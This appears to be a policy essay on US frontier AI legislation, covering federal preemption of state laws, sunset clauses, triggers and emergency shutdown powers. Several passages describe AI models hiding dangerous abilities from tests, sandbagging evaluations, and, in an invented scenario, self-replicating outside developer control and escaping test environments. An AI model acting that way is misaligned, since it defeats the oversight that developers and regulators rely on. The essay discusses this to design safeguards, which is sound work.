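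Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act avoids most of that. States could still protect minors, apply general laws to AI companies, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets statutes like the three frontier laws. The clause covers much less than the June draft but has no expiration date.

The wording of section 9(b) causes two further problems. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court could reasonably ask whether a duty that has bound developers since January 2026 is new. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives also bars state rules on reporting safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. If a developer built a dangerous model without passing that threshold,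 federal law would not require it to report an accident, and a state could not require it either.

The floor preemption in Trahan's November outline would remove that second problem if it let states cover smaller models. But judges would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but counted only incidents that injured someone. Its law would be stricter than the federal one on speed but weaker on coverage. Companies could wait years to learn whether a court would compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole.

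### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies operate nationwide and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of state laws could make the country fall behind China. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to a conflict in some online safety laws, which require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the collection or retention of the data needed to do so. Schruers added that small businesses would bear especially heavy costs and might withdraw from some states.

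CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from tax revenue generated by faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and few of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 concerned extreme risk.

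The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models. The three state laws have nearly identical transparency rules and apply to few companies. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when someone's life was in danger, would meet all three deadlines. The laws could diverge later, but so far legislators have mostly copied one another.

A model that escapes its developer's control will not stay within one state, and the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. These are better arguments for a national rule on extreme risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, agrees that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He argues that ordinary legal doctrine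 could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal requirements. On that view, a national standard does not need a clause that overrides state laws in advance.

### Objections to overriding the states

"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel on December 1, 2026, attacking the three-year bar. Keith reports the bar as part of the "Frontier AI Act", but it was in the June draft. Fiefia's argument applies even more strongly to section 9(b), which would never expire.

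METR's time horizon gives some idea of how much AI could change in three years. It would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubled every four. A state that found a new danger in the first year could do nothing about it for two more years. Congress could still act, but states have written these laws mainly because Congress has not acted.

Fast change can also make a state law obsolete, and a three-year bar on state laws would block some bad ones along with the good. The objection therefore supports shortening the bar more clearly than removing it.

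OpenAI had proposed that Congress adopt the main features of the three state laws nationally and then override the states. Khan warns that this could end working state laws years before Congress had anything to replace them with. She points out that preemption can take effect as soon as Congress enacts it, whereas the federal rules would need evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years later.

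The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a fault similar to the one Khan described in OpenAI's proposal. Section 9(b) has no delayed start, so if courts applied it to existing duties, California, New York and Illinois would lose their reporting and framework rules on the day the bill became law. The federal channel for incident reports might not open for another 180 days, and developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange audits. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal equivalent begins.

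Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative as written", mainly because of the state laws it would prevent in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects that as risks grow, states will be able to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026, and he fears that Congress would leave its 2026 framework in place long after it had become inadequate.

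An invented example shows what his judgment depends on. Suppose state laws prevent 4 percent of the harm from frontier AI, and a federal law would prevent 10 percent but needs a year to start working. Suppose also that harm is equally likely in each of three years, and that where the two laws overlap, only the stronger one counts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law, state laws unchanged | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
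| No federal law, states keep strengthening theirs | 4% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Federal law overrides states at once | 0% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Federal law overrides states when its duties begin | 4% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Federal floor, states keep strengthening their laws | 4% | 10% | 12% | 8.7% |

The federal law is better than current state laws, even if it overrides them immediately. It is worse only if states would have kept strengthening their laws.

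The evidence is mixed on whether states will act while Congress waits. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of the winners had promised to act on technology. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah. But the bill failed in the state senate the first time, after the White House opposed it, even though a state House committee had approved it unanimously.

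States would regain their powers when the bar expired after three years, but Congress could extend the bar, as it has repeatedly extended the learning period for commercial spaceflight. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, they expected technology companies to use the clause to ask courts to strike down state laws.

Bullock wrote that it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9(b), which he had not seen when he wrote, comes close to that. His worry about outdated rules still applies, because states could never again go further than Congress on those subjects.

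### The 2025 exchange in Lawfare

A year before these bills, contributors to the legal website Lawfare had argued about whether to accept a state law at hand or hold out for a federal one. Kevin Frazier opposed New York's RAISE Act after the state legislature passed it. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had called in 2024 for federal law to displace all state AI regulation. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, replied to all three. By his account nobody in the dispute denied the danger, and he shared their general skepticism about regulating AI. As he presents it, their case runs roughly as follows:

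1. Catastrophic AI risk calls for targeted rules.
2. States are badly placed to write and enforce them. Attorneys general have few resources, terms such as "appropriate" safeguards are vague, and one state's attitude to risk may not match the country's.
3. A federal law would be uniform and could be better.
4. So states should leave the matter to Congress.

Salib accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion, because it also assumes that Congress will offer a better law in time. He saw little reason to expect one. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and the ban on state laws then before Congress would have lasted ten years, longer than Trump's term. He also thought any law would share the RAISE Act's flaws, because every statute contains some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. Since most proposed AI bills were much worse, opponents who defeated this one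 would probably get a worse law or none.

In reply to the patchwork argument, he says that New York's law would have been the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so there was not yet another for it to conflict with. Other states might copy it, and if they wrote incompatible laws instead, Congress could override them then. Passing the state law therefore left Congress free to act later, while a ten-year ban would have stopped states from acting.

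Events since June 2025 have mostly supported Salib's argument. States did copy one another, and eighteen months later Congress had still not passed a frontier law. State legislation also did not hinder a federal proposal. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so if states had waited for Congress, its drafters would not have had that model.

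On one point, events supported waiting for Congress more than Salib expected. Within a year of his essay, members of both parties had offered a federal framework stronger than any state's, and senior officials had considered mandatory licensing of frontier models. Holding out for a serious federal proposal in 2025 was not foolish, but a proposal protects nobody until it becomes law. Meanwhile, New York's RAISE Act had become weaker. The version Salib defended carried penalties of $10 million to $30 million, while the final version has a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations.

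Salib's reasoning can also favor a flawed federal bill. In December 2026, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act could use it to urge Democrats to accept the July text rather than wait for a better one from a new Congress. But the RAISE Act took no existing protection away from New Yorkers, whereas section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would end state duties that already bind developers, possibly a year before the federal replacements began.

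## Laws written to change as knowledge grows

Congress can legislate on frontier AI while it is still learning about it, without settling everything in one vote. It has several ways to do this, though each can fail. It can require reports now, write restrictions that take effect when a specified event occurs, set an end date for the law, and give an official a power to use only in an emergency.

### Information first

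An information-first law makes companies disclose what they are doing, submit to audits and report accidents, but leaves them free to build and release their models. It may prevent some harm, because companies that must report break-ins have a reason to avoid them, but its main benefit is that the information helps lawmakers make a better decision later.

The worked example provides a way to value that benefit. In the example, a full law cost C, and the risk had a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, a 20 percent chance of causing harm before the next Congress could act. Suppose a reporting law raises from 50 to 80 percent the chance that the next Congress knows whether the risk is real.

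- If that Congress would pass the full law whenever it was unsure, the reports spare the country an unnecessary law in 27 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.3). They are then worth 27 percent of C, even if they prevent no harm themselves.
- If it would do nothing when unsure, the reports lead to a law in time to stop a real danger in 2.4 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3).

California's SB 53 is an enacted law of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would give the government information that the public rarely sees. Under the July text from the U.S. House, large developers would send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would also report to Congress each year on safety incidents, but with the companies' names removed, so members could not tell from the report whether one company kept having accidents.

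The weakness of such a law is that a company could lose control of a model every month, report each incident on time and carry on. The reports may also contain little, because the July text requires only the date of an incident, the reason it counts as one and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further details to regulations. The Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer after an incident, but would have no power to subpoena documents.

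The government has already tried investigating computer security failures without a statute. In 2022 it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks much as crash investigators study accidents. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service found a series of avoidable errors. But the board had no subpoena power and existed only under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

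Sam Liccardo (2026), who later organized the September letter to Johnson, wrote in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* that publishing safety protocols and test results "should not make us sleep much better", because tests of AI models are unreliable. He would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk. Companies that matched them would get protection from liability under state law. The standard would rise as the safest companies improved, without another vote in Congress. But if every company's precautions against some danger were inadequate, the companies with the best ones would still get the protection.

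### Triggers

A trigger is a condition in a law that activates a duty or power when met. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, set out the best-known version for AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under his version, if a model has capability X, its developer must delay release or development until protections Y are in place.

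In Karnofsky's main example, the rule applies to a model that can advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Determined users must be unable to get that advice out of the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights. Karnofsky expects such a rule to appeal to people who disagree about timing, because those who expect the capability soon would get protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive would expect to pay for little more than tests.

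The hard part is measuring whether a model has the dangerous capability. An ideal experiment would test whether untrained people with a laboratory and the model could produce a weapon, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the model's part over a chat program, to learn where novices get stuck. The most common tests are sets of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may lack it too. A legal trigger based on these questions would therefore restrict some harmless models, while one based on a more realistic test might take effect too late. Karnofsky would leave a buffer by starting the protections when a model seems close to the capability.

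Developers can also keep a model's score low without lying, by putting little effort into the test. A model often does better with different instructions, extra training or more tools, but a company that wants to release on schedule has little reason to try them. If Congress wrote such a trigger, it would do better to have government teams run the tests, although they too could miss a capability that the model hid.

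The accident exception in the spaceflight learning period is a trigger that has been enacted into law, but it only gives the FAA the power to act, which the agency did not use after the 2014 crash. If a trigger imposes a duty, an agency cannot simply decline to act.

Legislators may also fail to act on their own triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for pausing AI development that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that seemed deceptive or misaligned. It argues that companies should pause because models have now met or nearly met all of these conditions. An opponent could reply that the conditions were badly chosen, since a model can deceive its testers without being able to cause a catastrophe. If Congress wrote a trigger in 2027 and a model later met it, companies would have a strong reason to argue that Congress, too, had chosen the wrong test.

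Voluntary triggers are even easier to change. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company would have to persuade Congress, or the officials who applied the law, to weaken a trigger in a statute.

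### Sunset clauses

If Congress does nothing, an ordinary law continues, but a law with a sunset clause expires. In Federalist No. 26, Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument for the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which would make legislators publicly debate the need for an army again.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses suit newly recognized risks. People often overreact to a danger they have just noticed, and a second vote lets Congress correct the first with better information. Temporary laws also do not clearly take more political effort than permanent ones. They need another vote, but they are easier to pass at first, and opponents have less reason to fight for repeal of a law that will soon end. Gersen concedes that the second vote helps less if members study a bill carelessly because it is temporary.

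In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of certain semiautomatic rifles and large magazines for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of this assault weapons ban to a bill, but then rejected the bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban ended that September without its opponents having to show that it had failed. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, found that its effects on gun violence might be too small to measure reliably. Because owners had kept the weapons and magazines they already had, ten years was too short to see the ban's full effect.

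The USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, gave investigators new surveillance powers, many of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension and an intense debate, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 and made 14 permanent. It repeatedly renewed another, which covered business records. The public learned only in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the power expire in 2020. Congress could have reconsidered the power at each earlier renewal, but most members lacked the information they needed to do so well.

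The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It was due to expire on September 30, 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026), it lapsed during that autumn's 43-day government shutdown, and Congress revived it in the bill that ended the shutdown. Congress has since extended it to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11.

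Hardly anyone wanted the cyber law to end. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the White House wanted a long renewal, the House had voted to extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations supported the extension. But Rand Paul, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The sunset clause gave him leverage that had little to do with whether the law worked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law.

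This record supports much of Kysar's argument in *Lasting legislation* (2011) that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt's study of state sunset laws is more encouraging. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that these laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a deliberate choice instead of a habit.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends less on the law itself than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return without it. If the expiry of an AI law left companies with fewer duties, their allies in Congress could block renewal and be satisfied with the result, but if it brought back a dozen different state reporting rules, the same companies might lobby for renewal.

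### Reserve powers

A reserve power lets an official suspend development or release after finding an imminent danger. It can cover dangers that nobody thought to write into a trigger, but it only works if the official is willing to use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, FAA analysts estimated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA left it in service. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the planes three days later, after most other countries had.

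An official deciding whether to stop a model would have weaker evidence and a large cost to weigh. If a model earns its company $20 billion a year, a 45-day suspension costs the company about $2.5 billion. If the public loses the same amount, an order to prevent $1 billion in damage would do more harm than good even if the damage were certain. A 0.25 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, however, would be enough to justify the order. The FRONTIER Act's emergency authority could apply in both cases, since its definition of catastrophic risk starts at damage just above $1 billion.

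The official also has to learn of the danger in time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a licensed assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Only very large developers would have such assessors, so for a smaller company the Secretary would have to rely on the company's own reports or on a warning from someone else.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would hold the power instead and consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require companies to keep a means of shutdown, since an order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. State legislators had moved away from such a requirement, and CSIS found none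 in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. If Congress passed both federal bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act makes Commerce's procedure the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

An administration could use a reserve power to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to win a concession. Liccardo noted in May 2026 that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it. Officials who disagree that much about one company might also disagree about whether it is dangerous.

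Courts would provide only a partial check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who let a provisional order lapse instead of replacing it with a final one would have to defend it in court only if someone brought a constitutional claim. But the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order on the same subject. A court could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before halting a model. That would protect companies better but take longer, and a judge faced with secret technical evidence may defer to the government.

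### An invented staged statute

Suppose the President signs the following law on July 1, 2027, during the 120th Congress.

| Stage | When it starts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | At once | Frontier developers tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 72 hours about loss of control, stolen weights or alarming test results, and keep their test records |
| Audits | July 1, 2028 | Auditors chosen by the Center, and funded by a fee on developers, check the reports and repeat the most important tests |
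| Restrictions | When a model meets the trigger | The developer may not release the model or connect it to the internet until auditors confirm that its safeguards work; a court can review the restriction from the first day |
| Expiry | January 3, 2033 | The law ends unless Congress renews it |

The reports go to an existing office, so reporting does not have to wait for a new one. The 121st and 122nd Congresses each have a full term to amend or renew the law. While the law is in force, developers that report to the Center do not have to file state reports on the same incidents, but those state duties return if it expires.

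A model meets the trigger if it can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep a copy running for a week while a team tries to remove it. Government testers run ten trials on a closed network, and the model meets the trigger if it succeeds at least twice. A developer that refuses the test is treated as having failed it. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would meet the trigger in about 26 percent of such tests, and one with a rate of 30 percent would do so in about 85 percent.

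A model that recognized the test and hid the ability would never meet the trigger. So each year the auditors also run the test on a model that researchers have trained to hide the ability. If the test fails to detect the ability, the Center must warn Congress that a pass is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

In the first imagined future, the danger proves real in eighteen months. In the winter of 2027, three companies report that agents have left their test environments. Each incident looks minor on its own, but the Center sees a pattern and tells the auditors to look for it. In the autumn of 2028, they find a model that can keep a copy running for two days. In January 2029, a newer model succeeds in four of ten trials.

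A new Congress and a new president are just taking office, so Congress could not pass a law that month, but the restriction applies without a new law. Congress can then write a permanent law using eighteen months of records. If it had started with no law and passed the FRONTIER Act's July text in July 2029, the yearly audits would not have begun until July 2030.

The law could still fail to protect the country. The restriction binds only one developer, while a competitor may be a few months behind and Chinese laboratories are outside the law. It also begins only after someone has built and tested the model. If the first serious danger were an engineered virus, the trigger would not apply, and the law would give officials no reserve power.

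In the second future, no model meets the trigger by the end of 2032. If reporting costs the industry $20 million a year and audits cost $100 million, the law has cost $560 million over five and a half years and delayed no model. The 122nd Congress must decide whether the danger was absent or the test missed it. Members have a good reason to let the audits end if the test caught the deliberately deceptive model every year. But if it missed that model from 2030 onward, the later passes are little evidence that the danger was absent.

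Congress might not make that choice carefully. If the 2015 cyber law is a guide, leaders could extend the AI law for three months at a time in spending bills, or one committee chair could demand something unrelated in return for renewal. If the law did lapse, some protection might remain. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can change behavior even after they expire. A company that had built secure storage for its model weights, for example, would probably keep using it.

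### Objections from both sides

Skeptics can object that a reporting law is the first step toward licensing, because adding another duty is easier once an office has a list of companies, a staff and a stream of alarming reports. Some evidence supports this. In 2015 Congress encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks, and in 2022 it passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report them. CSIS found that state legislators had dropped a requirement for outside evaluations from the final versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Illinois then adopted one.

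Neither path has led to licensing so far, and each new duty required another vote. The expiry date gives skeptics a further safeguard, because supporters would need 60 senators to renew the law as well as to pass it. But someone who thinks even audits go too far would be right to expect more pressure for audits once the reports began.

Advocates of a halt fear that a staged law would reassure the public without making anyone safer. Companies could advertise that they had passed federal audits while they built more dangerous systems. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which discusses a treaty based on if-then commitments, raises the objection that countries might race to the brink and then be unable to stop. In the invented statute, nothing slows development until a model can survive outside its developer's control. Anyone who expects that to happen in 2027 and to be irreversible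 would consider the delay a fatal flaw. A lower trigger would help only if the tests could detect the danger earlier.

The reports could still help advocates of a halt by giving them evidence that other people would accept. Supporting the law would hurt their cause only if the law made a halt less likely, for instance because Congress believed it had dealt with the subject.

### Disagreements that would remain

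Writing a law in stages makes disagreement over forecasts less important. A member who expects dangerous AI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2050 can vote for the same trigger, because each expects a different part of the law to matter. Today they have to agree only on what evidence would make restrictions necessary. An expiry date also reduces the fear that a mistake will be permanent, although it creates a risk that a good law will lapse by accident.

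Even with these devices, no one would know whether a clear warning will come while people can still respond. Members who distrust the administration will also distrust its emergency orders, however carefully Congress writes the procedure. The disputes over state laws and China's response would also continue, because a trigger would halt an American model whatever Chinese laboratories were doing.

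Some of the old argument would continue over the wording of the trigger. A senator who opposes restrictions can ask for eight successes out of ten instead of two, and one who wants a halt can ask for a condition that existing models already meet. Negotiators might spend as long on that number as they would have spent on the restriction itself.
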